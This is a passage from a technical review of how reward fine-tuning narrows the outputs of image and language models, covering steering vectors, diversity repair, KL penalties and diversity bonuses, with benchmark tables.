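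The fall to 51.9 is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results. The length of training may partly explain the difference, because Tan and colleagues found that performance on other benchmarks fell as training continued, even as the GenEval score kept rising. The KL penalty may matter too. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 on GenEval with and without it, but on a separate set of prompts the ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty and fell to 0.44 without it. The starting model also makes a difference, since the same GenEval training lowered the average of another generator, BAGEL, only from 83.2 to 77.5.

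### Poses, outlines and depth maps

Users can also control a picture with another picture, such as a stick figure showing a pose or a map showing how far away each part of the scene should be. ControlNet adds this ability to Stable Diffusion. *Heeding the Inner Voice* (2025) describes a successor, ControlNet++, as adding a reward for following the user's input. A detector extracts the outline or map from the generated picture, and training reduces the difference between it and the one the user supplied.

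*CPO* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of DPO for the same purpose and applies it to poses as well. It keeps the picture fixed and compares two poses, the correct one and a slightly wrong one. Ordinary DPO would compare two pictures and favor the one that fits the pose better. If that picture also has a flaw, such as the round smudge on a motorcycle in one of the paper's examples, training would favor the flaw too. At the same pose accuracy, CPO produced more realistic pictures than DPO.

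| What the user supplies | ControlNet | ControlNet++ | CPO | Score on real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of objects and surfaces | 32.6 | 43.6 | 44.8 | 55.1 |
| Pose, in photographs | 72.5 | | 88.0 | 92.5 |
| Pose, in artworks | 34.5 | | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| Outlines | 34.7 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 100 |
| Depth map (error, lower is better) | 35.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 0 |

The last column gives the best possible score, since the detectors make mistakes even on real pictures. CPO started from ControlNet for poses and from ControlNet++ for the rest, so comparing it with those models shows the effect of the added training alone. The detectors that scored the pictures also helped produce the training data, which could inflate the gains. But in a small study of depth maps, annotators also favored CPO, choosing its picture as the most faithful 47% of the time and ControlNet++'s 40%.

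CPO learned poses only from photographs, so testing it on artworks shows whether the gain carries over. It became much better at matching poses in artworks, but its pictures as a group moved further from real artworks, with FID, the usual measure of that distance, rising from 32.2 to 39.9. On photographs, the same training reduced the distance. Lyu and colleagues think the narrow training data is the likely cause and point to a similar pattern in GLIGEN, another model trained on the same photographs. The training may therefore make a cartoon less convincing even as it makes the pose more accurate.

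### Reward, data and stage

The training stage explains the least about whether control is lost. Supervised fine-tuning narrowed Think and then made Instruct more varied again, while DPO had a large effect on one line and a small effect on the other. A stage's effect depends on what it teaches and how much variety earlier stages have left.

Of the parts of training that might decide whether control is lost, the content of the reward has the best evidence, at least for image generators. With the same model and algorithm, changing the reward, and sometimes the prompts too, turned a severe loss of control into a clear gain. Chang and colleagues found something similar in a language model, which became much easier to steer when the reward measured steering error. But rewarding a model for following instructions protects only the kinds of instruction-following that the reward can measure, and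 only on prompts like those in training.

Broad data probably helps because it exposes the model to more of the requests and answers that users will later want. The evidence is weaker here, since Think and Instruct differ in several ways, and Dierking and colleagues used deliberately one-sided data. A better experiment would train copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts, with some copies learning from two teachers and others from ten. It would then fine-tune each copy with a reward for either general preference or following instructions. Testing every version on unusual requests and measuring the diversity of its outputs would show how much of the loss of control comes from the data and how much from the reward.

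## Are the lost outputs erased or only made unlikely?

When a reward-tuned image model stops producing some kind of picture, it may have lost the ability to draw it, or it may still be able to but almost never do so. In the second case, somebody could bring the missing pictures back without teaching the model anything new. Recent experiments support the second explanation for several image models. But these experiments recover the pictures by changing the model's internals or going back to the original model, which most users can't do.

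### How far diversity falls

*ReNFT* (Bao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures within-prompt diversity by generating 12 pictures from different starting noise for each of 100 prompts, which gives 66 pairs per prompt. DreamSim, a network built to reflect how similar two pictures look to people, converts each picture into a list of numbers and computes the distance between the two lists in each pair. The diversity score is the average distance over the pairs and then over the prompts. A score of zero would mean that, for each prompt, DreamSim converts all 12 pictures into the same list.

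On PickScore's test prompts, SD3.5-M scored 0.242 before fine-tuning, 0.122 after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore, and 0.119 after DiffusionNFT training on PickScore. Training with GenEval, which rewards correct objects and counts, lowered the score on another set of prompts from 0.339 to 0.176 with Flow-GRPO and to 0.149 with DiffusionNFT. The Flow-GRPO comparisons are cleaner because the DiffusionNFT models, unlike the others, ran without guidance.

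Meral and colleagues measured distances with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and got almost the same result. A public SD3.5-M model tuned on PickScore with Flow-GRPO kept 52% of the original model's within-prompt diversity. By the same measure, the Flow-GRPO model of Bao and colleagues kept 53%. With an empty prompt, the model Meral and colleagues tested kept 85%, so it still drew a fairly wide range of pictures.

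These averages can't show whether any kind of picture has disappeared. Suppose a model draws four kinds of horse equally often, and the distance between two pictures is 1 if they show different kinds and 0 if they show the same kind. The average distance is 0.75. If training removes two kinds and leaves the others equally common, the average drops to 0.5. It also drops to 0.5 if all four kinds survive, one with 68% of the pictures and the others with about 11% each.

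### The same shift for every prompt

Meral and colleagues' fixed vectors, which make a frozen original model imitate its reward-tuned version, show how small a change can reproduce the effects of reward training. SD3.5-M passes a set of vectors, called tokens, through a series of layers called blocks. Some tokens represent patches of the picture and others represent pieces of the prompt. After each block, Meral and colleagues added a constant vector s to every token's vector h:

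h̃ = h + s

The constant was the same for every prompt and random seed. It varied only with the block, the type of token (image or text), the guidance branch, and whether the step came early or late in denoising. In total, there were 188 vectors containing about 289,000 numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA that Flow-GRPO trained.

To fit the vectors, they generated pictures with the tuned model and added noise to them. They gave each noisy picture to both the tuned model and the frozen original with its added vectors, then adjusted the vectors to bring the two predicted velocities closer together. They did not use the reward in the fitting. Adding the average difference between the two models' activations instead recovered 12% to 79% of the gain in reward on the image models, compared with 90.0% to 96.3% for the fitted vectors.

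The fitted vectors also reproduced the side effects. The table gives each quantity as a share of the original model's value, for two SD3.5-M models tuned on PickScore. Color variation is the variance of the color channels within a picture.

| Quantity | Tuned with KL penalty | Original plus vectors | Tuned without KL penalty | Original plus vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt diversity | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.456 | 0.457 |
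| Empty-prompt diversity | 0.850 | 0.847 | | |
| Color variation | 0.550 | 0.542 | 0.379 | 0.377 |

A model can therefore lose half its within-prompt diversity while keeping all its original weights, which is the best evidence that such a loss doesn't require erasing anything. However, Meral and colleagues compared diversity only for these two models, so the match may not hold for the four other image models, including the one whose training changed all the weights.

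The fitted vectors raised the original model's PickScore by 1.4 points, whereas random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.7. Meral and colleagues also used Flow-GRPO to train only the vectors, starting from zero. The gains on both PickScore and lettering were slightly larger than those from ordinary Flow-GRPO.

The fitted vectors don't reproduce the tuned model exactly. They closed 88% of the average squared gap in velocity for the PickScore model but only 69% for the lettering model. Meral and colleagues claim only that a constant shift is enough to produce most of the gain, not that the tuned model needs one. Its weights could also have changed in other ways that barely affect the reward.

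### How a constant can depend on the prompt

One set of constants can help a model write both "Tacos Save Lives" on a food truck and "Honor Above All" on a shield, because the words come from the prompt and the constants change how strongly those words affect the picture.

This happens in the attention layers. Each picture token has a query vector, q, which the network compares with a key vector from every other token to decide how much information to take from it. Let m be the share of a picture token's attention that goes to the prompt. If every text key shifts by the same vector δ, the new share m′ satisfies

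m′/(1 − m′) = [m/(1 − m)] · exp(q·δ/√d)

where d is the length of the query vector. The shift δ is constant, but q depends on the prompt and on the part of the picture. Suppose two patches each give the prompt 20% of their attention. If the exponential factor is 2 for a patch that will become a sign, its share rises to 33%. If the factor is ½ for a patch of sky, its share falls to 11%. The sign then takes in more of the requested wording and the sky takes in less.

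The formula is exact for a single attention operation when all the text keys shift uniformly and the query and picture keys don't change. In SD3.5-M, normalization usually makes the shift differ between tokens, which gives the prompt another way to influence the result.

Meral and colleagues tested this route by replacing the text keys and values that image tokens attend to with those from the original model. The model with added vectors then kept only 21% of its lettering gain and 11% of its PickScore gain. The reward-tuned models kept 26% and 25% of their gains, respectively, so they seem to depend on the same route.

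### Learning a new face

Supervised training on a new subject gave a different result. DreamBooth teaches an image model one person or object from a few pictures. Meral and colleagues invented six people, trained a DreamBooth LoRA on ten pictures of each, and fitted constant vectors to the results. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial likeness. A LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors, but whose effect can vary with the input, recovered 81% to 91%. For a cat toy, the vectors reproduced the general appearance but missed details of its painted face.

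After reinforcement learning, by contrast, the small LoRA had no detectable advantage over the vectors on the image models tested. This supports Meral and colleagues' hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly steers a model towards what it can already compute.

The contrast is less sharp than it looks, though. A constant shift moved outputs most of the way towards a face the model had never learned, so a high recovery rate doesn't prove that training added nothing new. The percentages also measure different things, since PickScore can rise without the fine detail that makes a face recognizable.

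### Repairing a collapsed model

Bao and colleagues tried to restore diversity after it had collapsed in SD3.5-M models tuned with DiffusionNFT. They first generated images from an empty prompt. The original model produced unrelated subjects in many styles. After training on PickScore, a fixed set of nine images converged on warm, highly detailed portraits of women. After training on GenEval, the images converged on single full-length figures against plain backgrounds. They call the type of image that the outputs converge on the "hub".

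The program uses the hub to choose prompts for the repair. It generates 24 pictures from an empty prompt, then uses a separate network that matches pictures with text to compare them with 1,000 candidate prompts. It keeps the prompts least like the hub, because the model's bias should be easiest to see on those.

For each prompt, the program then makes two pictures from the same starting noise. The tuned model performs two of every three denoising steps for both. For the first picture, the frozen original model performs the remaining step, which pulls the result towards what the model drew before tuning. For the second, the tuned model performs that step with an empty prompt, which pulls the result towards the hub. The original reward ranks the two pictures, and training moves the model towards the winner and away from the loser. With PickScore, if the first picture wins in fewer than half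 the pairs, the program reverses the closest decisions until it wins in half.

After 50 updates, DreamSim diversity had risen by 58.8% in the PickScore model and 55.0% in the GenEval model. These percentages are relative to a very low starting diversity, so the table also shows how much of the lost diversity came back. The last two rows show results from the same experiment on two sizes of another generator, FLUX.2 klein.

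| Model and reward | Before reward training | After DiffusionNFT | After repair | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 0.242 | 0.119 | 0.189 | 57% |
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 0.339 | 0.149 | 0.231 | 43% |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B, PickScore | 0.246 | 0.127 | 0.169 | 35% |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B, PickScore | 0.232 | 0.130 | 0.175 | 44% |

The repaired SD3.5-M models kept 98.9% of the tuned model's PickScore and 99.0% of its GenEval score. The PickScore figure understates the loss, because the untuned model already had 92% of the tuned model's PickScore. The repair lost about 14% of the improvement that reward training had brought on PickScore and 3% of the improvement on GenEval.

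The PickScore repair was also unstable. Diversity peaked after about 35 updates and then started to fall. The route that used the original model won 84% of the comparisons at the start, but fewer than half by about the twentieth update. The reward still favored the hub, and continued training began to move the model back towards it.

### Does recovery show that nothing was erased?

Bao and colleagues conclude that collapse is "suppression, not deletion". They reason that online reward training uses only pictures the model generates, so it can shift probability among things the model could already draw but need not remove any of them.

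The frozen original model took part in the repair and may have supplied some of the restored variety, so the repair can't confirm that the lost outputs survived in the tuned model. The tuned models are LoRAs, so anyone who has the files can switch the LoRA off and get every lost picture back, along with the old reward score. In that sense, the tuning could not have deleted anything. It is less clear whether the model can still produce those pictures with the LoRA switched on.

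In principle, training a model on its own samples can also destroy abilities. The same weights produce many kinds of picture, so changing them can damage a kind that never appears among the samples, because no training preserves it. A more demanding test would try to recover lost pictures from a model whose weights had all changed, without using the original model.

In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), Harrington, Koepke and colleagues used a method that could test whether lost outputs are still reachable. They kept the model and prompt fixed and adjusted the starting noise for a set of four pictures until the pictures looked different from one another. DreamSim diversity rose from 0.262 to 0.457 for SDXL-Turbo and from 0.307 to 0.446 for Flux Schnell, with little change in a preference score for quality. Bringing back the variety these two models had lost didn't require the original models they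 were distilled from. But the study examined them as distilled models and didn't test the effects of reward training.

Constant vectors can restore variety in distilled models too. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the slower model handle the first of a distilled SD3-Medium's four steps. DINOv3 diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312 with the last three steps unchanged. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) had reported a similar effect. Tang and colleagues then trained constant vectors to imitate the slower model's first step, which brought diversity to 0.294. The vectors are the same for every prompt and seed, so the differences between pictures must come from how the frozen distilled model responds to its starting noise.

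Research on deliberate erasure shows why one test isn't enough. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish models that avoid a concept from models that have lost it. They examined versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been altered by various methods to remove an object or a painter's style. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the supposedly erased concept under three conditions.

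| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Optimized text input | Original model draws the first 10 of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% |

UCE looked effective until someone searched for inputs that would bring the erased concept back. STEREO withstood that search but often completed a picture of the erased concept that the original model had started. Gradient ascent came closest to removing the concept, but it also made the model worse at drawing unrelated things. No similar set of tests appears to exist for the looks that reward training suppresses. In the closest experiment, Guo and colleagues gave DanceFlux pictures that already had the requested ugliness, and the model made them more conventional. This could happen whether the model had lost the ability to produce ugly pictures or had only become less likely to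 produce them.

### Other kinds of training

Meral and colleagues studied eight tuned models, including two video models, all of which came from policy-gradient training. DiffusionNFT works differently but also learns from pictures the model generates. The results may not extend to DPO or reward backpropagation.

The argument that training only redistributes existing outputs doesn't apply to DPO, because its fixed training set may include pictures the model would never have generated. Reward backpropagation uses the model's own pictures, but it follows the score's gradient, which can lead to pictures the original model would never have generated.

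For language models, *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the effect of DPO as a fixed shift in the model's final hidden state. The mathematics is exact when training compares two next tokens, because the gap between their log-probabilities changes along one direction. But different pairs of tokens can have different directions, so the result doesn't show that DPO as a whole is one constant shift.

Some evidence from language models also suggests that the loss is reversible. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) put a block of pretrained layers back into post-trained models from three families. On open-ended questions, this increased the variety of correct answers while keeping most answers correct, and the choice of layers mattered. The models had gone through full post-training pipelines, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward step. As in Bao and colleagues' repair, the recovery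 also relied partly on the original model.

### What a user can still reach

Anyone running an open model can change its activations, search for better starting noise or switch off a LoRA. Scaling the shift up or down could also give users a setting for its strength. With a commercial service, users can often change only the prompt and perhaps the seed.

Prompts have much less effect than changes inside the model. On SD3.5-M, Meral and colleagues' vectors raised the original model's PickScore by 1.43 points, while adding a fixed phrase of quality words to the prompt raised it by 0.06. Even an artificial prompt token, fitted by an earlier method to imitate reward-tuned models, recovered only 7% to 32% of those models' gains. These experiments pushed the original model towards the tuned one. Nobody seems to have measured how well prompts can push a tuned model back, but if they are equally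 weak in that direction, users could be unable to reach pictures that a researcher could recover easily.

Generating more pictures helps only if the lost kind is still reasonably common. If a style makes up 5% of a model's output for a prompt, 59 pictures give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If training cuts its share to 0.1%, the user needs about 3,000 for the same chance.

Asking for the missing feature by name usually seems the better option, but it can fail even when the model draws that feature without being asked. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured separately which attributes image models produce from a general prompt and which they produce on request. Stable Diffusion 2.1 rarely varied the color of a refrigerator by default but did so readily when the prompt named a color, so its default images understated what it could do. The study also found attributes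 that appeared in response to general prompts but rarely when requested, and it lists "closed refrigerator" among the unexpected failures. For these attributes, a user may do better with a vaguer prompt and more seeds. The study doesn't compare models before and after reward training.

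## Can regularization preserve control?

Regularization adds a term to the training objective, usually a KL penalty, that discourages unwanted changes in the model. The KL penalty can protect picture quality and some diversity, and newer methods preserve more diversity at the same reward. But the main experiments with these methods don't test whether a tuned model still follows unusual requests, so they haven't yet shown that regularization preserves control.

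### The penalty in a language model

The training program estimates the KL divergence from answers the model has just generated, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible answer. For each answer, the program subtracts β times the log-ratio log p_θ(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x) from the score.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and training has moved them to 90% and 10%. The log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61. With β at 0.1, the common answer loses about 0.06 from its score and the rare one gains about 0.16. To keep its 90% share, the common answer's original score must be 0.22 higher than the rare one's.

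The correction works only if the model still sometimes writes the rare answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that the penalty gives a signal only for outputs the model generates. If the rare answer's probability fell to 0.1%, its bonus would rise to about 0.62, but the bonus would rarely apply because the model would hardly ever write that answer.

Some versions of the penalty don't pull the model back toward its reference at all. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training that adds the log-ratio directly to the loss and treats the sampled answers as fixed. The reference model's probability is then a constant and drops out of the gradient. The remaining term lowers the probability of whatever the model has just written, whether or not the reference model would have written it. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that some versions of GRPO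 may have estimated the forward KL when their developers meant to use the reverse. A published value of β therefore doesn't prove that training kept the model close to its reference.

### The penalty in a flow model

The probability of a finished picture is too hard to compute, so image methods compare the two models one denoising step at a time. In Flow-GRPO's random sampler, each step moves the picture to a point set by the predicted velocity and then adds Gaussian noise. The tuned model and the reference model add the same amount of noise, so the divergence between their steps depends only on how far apart those points are:

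KL_t = (Δt/2) · [σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t]² · ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − v_ref(x_t, t)‖²

Here Δt is the step size and σ_t sets the amount of noise. The sampler fixes everything except the last factor, so the penalty is a weighted squared difference between the two velocities.

Adding this up over all the steps gives the divergence between complete paths from noise to picture. The divergence between the finished pictures can't be larger than that, so a very small penalty guarantees similar pictures. But the penalty can be large even when the mix of finished pictures is unchanged. Suppose half of all starting noises lead to a horse facing left and half to a horse facing right, and training swaps the two halves. A user who tries many seeds gets the same mix of horses, but the velocities have changed a lot, so the penalty is high.

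This is Passaro and colleagues' main objection. The faster methods they build on have an even looser link to the finished pictures. These methods add noise back to finished pictures, compare velocities on the result, and weight the steps by rule of thumb. *GROW* (2026) uses the same squared difference to tune a text-to-speech model, and treats it as an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the two models' outputs.

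Developers set the strength of the penalty, β, by experiment. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, because the model has fewer choices when editing and collapses more easily.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the penalty

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on three rewards, with and without the KL penalty. Before training, the model scored 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on lettering and 21.72 on PickScore. The last two columns give results on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts not used in training. DeQA is a network that rates image quality.

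| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | | | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The penalty barely reduced reward, although training took longer. On GenEval and lettering, it prevented a large drop in image quality. Liu and colleagues say that stopping the unpenalized run early would not have had the same effect.

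With PickScore, quality held up with or without the penalty, probably because PickScore overlaps with the quality measures. But without the penalty, the pictures converged on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical results. Liu and colleagues say the penalty prevents this collapse in diversity, but they support the claim with example pictures, not a diversity score. Measurements by Meral and colleagues suggest a smaller benefit, with 52% of the original diversity kept with the penalty and 46% without it.

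Reward backpropagation is also prone to this problem. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the pictures became much less varied and matched their prompts less well. Their method, SQDF, takes one denoising step, estimates the finished picture and follows the reward's gradient back through that step only. It subtracts a KL penalty for the step and reuses stored pictures, including rare ones with high scores. They report that it reaches high rewards while preserving diversity.

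### Penalizing changes in the pictures themselves

Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity penalty but add a second reward, which depends on the whole group of pictures the model has drawn for a prompt. They call the method Distributional Functional Rewards, or DFR. In its main version, based on a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a picture x earns

r_MMD(x) = (average distance from x to the model's other pictures) − (average distance from x to the reference model's pictures)

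The first term rewards pictures that differ from the rest of the group. The second rewards pictures like those the model generated before tuning, which the program represents with eight samples per prompt. Training subtracts the group's average from this reward, multiplies the result by a weight λ and adds it to the picture's advantage.

Suppose a group contains four identical glossy portraits and one rough sketch at a distance of 1 from each portrait. The reference model's pictures are on average 0.6 from the sketch and 0.8 from the portraits. The sketch scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Each portrait scores 0.25 − 0.8 = −0.55, because it is at a distance of 0 from three of the other four pictures. Before the weighting, the sketch scores 0.95 higher than each portrait.

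A second version uses the Fréchet distance (FD), which FID also uses, to compare the mean and spread of image features with those of the original model. A third version uses DreamSim and rewards an image only for differing from the rest of its group.

A model that has barely trained looks diverse because it has barely changed, so Passaro and colleagues compared models at equal reward. They took the first checkpoint of each run to reach a given score, and included a setting only if all three of its runs reached that score. The baseline is RAM, a fast form of reward-weighted regression with only the velocity penalty. The table gives DreamSim diversity for models that scored 0.96 on the trained task.

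| Method | GenEval training, GenEval prompts | GenEval training, DrawBench prompts | Lettering training, lettering prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.302 | 0.274 | 0.258 |
| RAM, most diverse setting | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.192 |
| DFR, MMD | 0.196 | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| DFR, FD | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.213 |
| DFR, DreamSim | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.224 |

The headline 29% gain in diversity is an increase from 0.174 to 0.225. It comes from the version trained with a reward for DreamSim diversity, although the test used a branch of the DreamSim network that none of the versions trained on. Even this version lost a quarter of the original model's diversity, and its advantage over RAM on DrawBench was 13%. The MMD and FD versions gained less diversity, but their pictures stayed closer to the original model's. On GenEval prompts, they reduced the FID between the tuned and original models'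 pictures from 120 to about 111.

Much of the benefit can come from tuning the ordinary penalty. On lettering, raising RAM's penalty from 2 to 5 (on a different scale from the β values above) increased diversity from 0.128 to 0.192 at the same reward, though training took twice as long. Adding DFR afterwards gave a smaller gain. DFR would have looked much better than it is if Passaro and colleagues had compared it only with a weakly penalized baseline.

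### Giving every good answer the same weight

GX-Chen and colleagues change the score instead of the penalty. Under the usual objective, two equally good answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), cancels this imbalance. In each batch, it finds z, the answer that the reference model considers most likely among those scoring above a chosen threshold. Every other answer y above the threshold then gets the score

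R(z) + β[log p_ref(z) − log p_ref(y)]

Answers below the threshold keep their original scores.

If the reference model gives one correct answer 19 times as often as another, and both score 1, MARA at β = 0.1 raises the rarer answer's score to about 1.29, which makes the two equally common. MARA needs the reference model's probability for a whole output, which a language model provides directly but a flow model doesn't.

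When the task was to answer "1" or "2", ordinary training nearly always collapsed to one number, while many MARA runs gave both about equally often. The results were more mixed for open-ended chat, where GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B using the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, with and without MARA.

| Model | Training reward | Score from another reward model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
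|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA and RLOO reached training rewards close enough for a fair comparison. MARA produced more varied wording and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. But its answers were about as varied in meaning as RLOO's, and less varied than before training. One likely reason is that the bonus depends on the probability of the exact text, so a reworded answer can earn it as easily as one with a new idea.

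The method had a similar effect when GX-Chen and colleagues used it to design drug molecules. In one task, it found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard algorithm. It did not improve on a measure of broader structural variety (59 against 67, with a large spread between runs).

Sinha and colleagues propose a related correction, inverse probability scaling, to keep training from reinforcing an outcome more strongly just because it is already common.

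### Changing the divergence

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reverse KL in training on questions with checkable answers. Before this training, the model answers each question eight times. The questions it usually gets right form an easy set, and the rest form a hard set. On the hard set, the model trains on the reward with no penalty. On the easy set, it trains only to stay close to the original model, using either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

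For the forward KL, this amounts to lowering −log p_θ(a|q), where a is a correct answer that the original model gave to question q, so the model keeps training on its own old answers. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that a forward-KL penalty need not be "mass-covering" when training adds it to a reward. That warning doesn't apply here because the easy questions have no reward, and the only target is the model's earlier answers.

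Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries using Bird, a set of database questions. Spider is a different set. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent. With 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right. The last column averages six mathematics tests, each allowing at least eight attempts.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
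|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon versions kept the model's mathematical ability while it learned an unrelated skill. Surprisingly, the reverse KL did worse on mathematics than no penalty, although it is meant to keep the model close to where it started. This may not be a general result. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on mathematics itself, the model averaged 68.0 with the reverse KL and 67.7 with no penalty. The gains from the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon versions may also come as much from rehearsing old answers as from the choice of divergence.

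One of their variants shows why equal reward matters. When every question served for both exploration and rehearsal, the model solved 76.6% of Bird questions within 16 attempts, more than any other model in the table. But it solved only 57.4% on the first attempt, fewer than plain GRPO, so it had kept more variety partly by learning less.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* approximates the forward KL within each group of sampled answers. Its method, DMPO, gives answer i a target share proportional to exp(rᵢ/α), where rᵢ is the answer's score and a smaller α favors high scores more strongly. It computes the model's own shares from each answer's average log-probability per token, then adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. If two of four answers score 1, the others score 0, and α is 1, the targets are about 37% for each good answer and 13% for each bad one.

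On hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, DMPO's solutions reached 43.9% of the quality of near-optimal ones, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. But DMPO's target covers only answers in the group, so it can't preserve a kind of answer the model has stopped producing.

### Bonuses for being different

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduces DRIFT, which changes GRPO for images in three places:

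- For each prompt, the model draws twice as many pictures as it needs, and training uses a half that lie close together. This tends to leave out extreme scores, which would sharpen the distribution most.
- Training adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt, with more noise in the early denoising steps, so that one prompt leads to a wider range of pictures.
- Each finished picture earns a bonus proportional to its distance from the rest of its group.

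Depending on the comparison, DRIFT's images were 4% to 81% more diverse than those of competing methods at equal reward, and their reward was 14% to 56% higher at equal diversity. These figures aren't comparable with DFR's 29%, because the baselines and rewards differ. However, Passaro and colleagues note that DRIFT's distance bonus is the same as DFR's DreamSim reward.

According to a theorem in the paper, the bonus leaves the best possible policy unchanged. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula, in which the bonuses over a denoising run add up to λ times the (discounted) distance of the finished picture from the others. For example, a picture that scores 0.95 would beat one that scores 1.00 if its distance bonus were 0.10 larger. The bonus probably works because it changes the objective. The paper traces the collapse partly to the original objective, so a bonus that left that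 objective unchanged could not fix it.

Two other methods combine diversity bonuses with a more selective penalty. DiverseGRPO clusters each group of pictures by content and gives smaller clusters a larger bonus, so a lone watercolor among seven photographs can earn more than any of them. It also applies a stronger KL penalty early in training. GARDO applies its KL penalty selectively and raises the reward of good pictures that are far from their nearest neighbors. Limiting the bonus to good pictures matters because a malformed picture is also very different from the rest.

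### Does staying close to the original model limit the reward?

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* argues that keeping a model close to its starting point limits how well it can learn new content. The usual formula supports this. If the original model gets a requested arrangement right 24% of the time, as SD3.5-M did on average for relative position, training with a pass/fail reward can reach 99% only if the regularization weight β is about 0.17 or less.

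Passaro and colleagues found that RAM's GenEval score fell as the penalty increased, from 0.96 with a penalty of 2 to 0.95 with 3 and 0.94 with 4. Li and colleagues similarly found that with a reverse-KL coefficient above 0.02, their model did not outperform one trained without a penalty.

Some of this gap may reflect slower training rather than a lasting limit. Every RAM run had the same computing budget, and in the Flow-GRPO experiments the penalized runs caught up with the unpenalized ones after longer training. *SAGE* (2026) argues that weakening the penalty can widen the range of answers but often makes training unstable, which leads to exploited rewards or worse accuracy on the first attempt. It proposes reshaping the reference distribution rather than abandoning it.

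Li and colleagues reply more directly by dividing the questions. Staying close to the old answers doesn't help on questions the model usually gets wrong, so they apply the penalty only where the old answers were good. DFR is another option, since all three versions reached 0.96 on GenEval with more diversity than RAM had at that score. A penalty does limit the reward if it is strong enough and applies everywhere, but developers can loosen that limit in several ways.

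### More variety is not more obedience

The main results of these studies concern diversity, image quality, and accuracy on the trained task or related ones. They don't include how often a tuned model produces an angry face or a dim, blurry photograph when asked. Passaro and colleagues found similar ImageReward and PickScore results for DFR and RAM, and Kang and colleagues used the same kind of scores to check whether pictures still matched their prompts. But Guo and colleagues found that reward models often favor polish over an unusual request, so a good score can't establish that the tuned model follows such requests.

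Some of the remedies could make a model worse at following instructions. Suppose a user asks for the solution to a mathematics problem in rhyme, and the automatic check covers only the final number. The original model gives a correct rhyming answer 90% of the time, a correct plain answer 5% of the time and a wrong answer 5% of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each kind is a single answer. Ordinary training with a KL penalty keeps the ratio of rhyming to plain answers at 18 to 1. MARA makes them equally common, so half of the requests for rhyme get plain answers. The output is more varied, but the user has less control over it. If the check also covered rhyme, plain answers would fall below the threshold and the problem would disappear.

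A bonus for visual difference carries the same risk, because a photograph stands out in a group of requested woodcuts. DFR's MMD version partly protects against this by pulling pictures towards what the original model drew for the same prompt. A photograph then loses reward if the original model drew woodcuts when asked. The FD version offers weaker protection because it pools its statistics across prompts.

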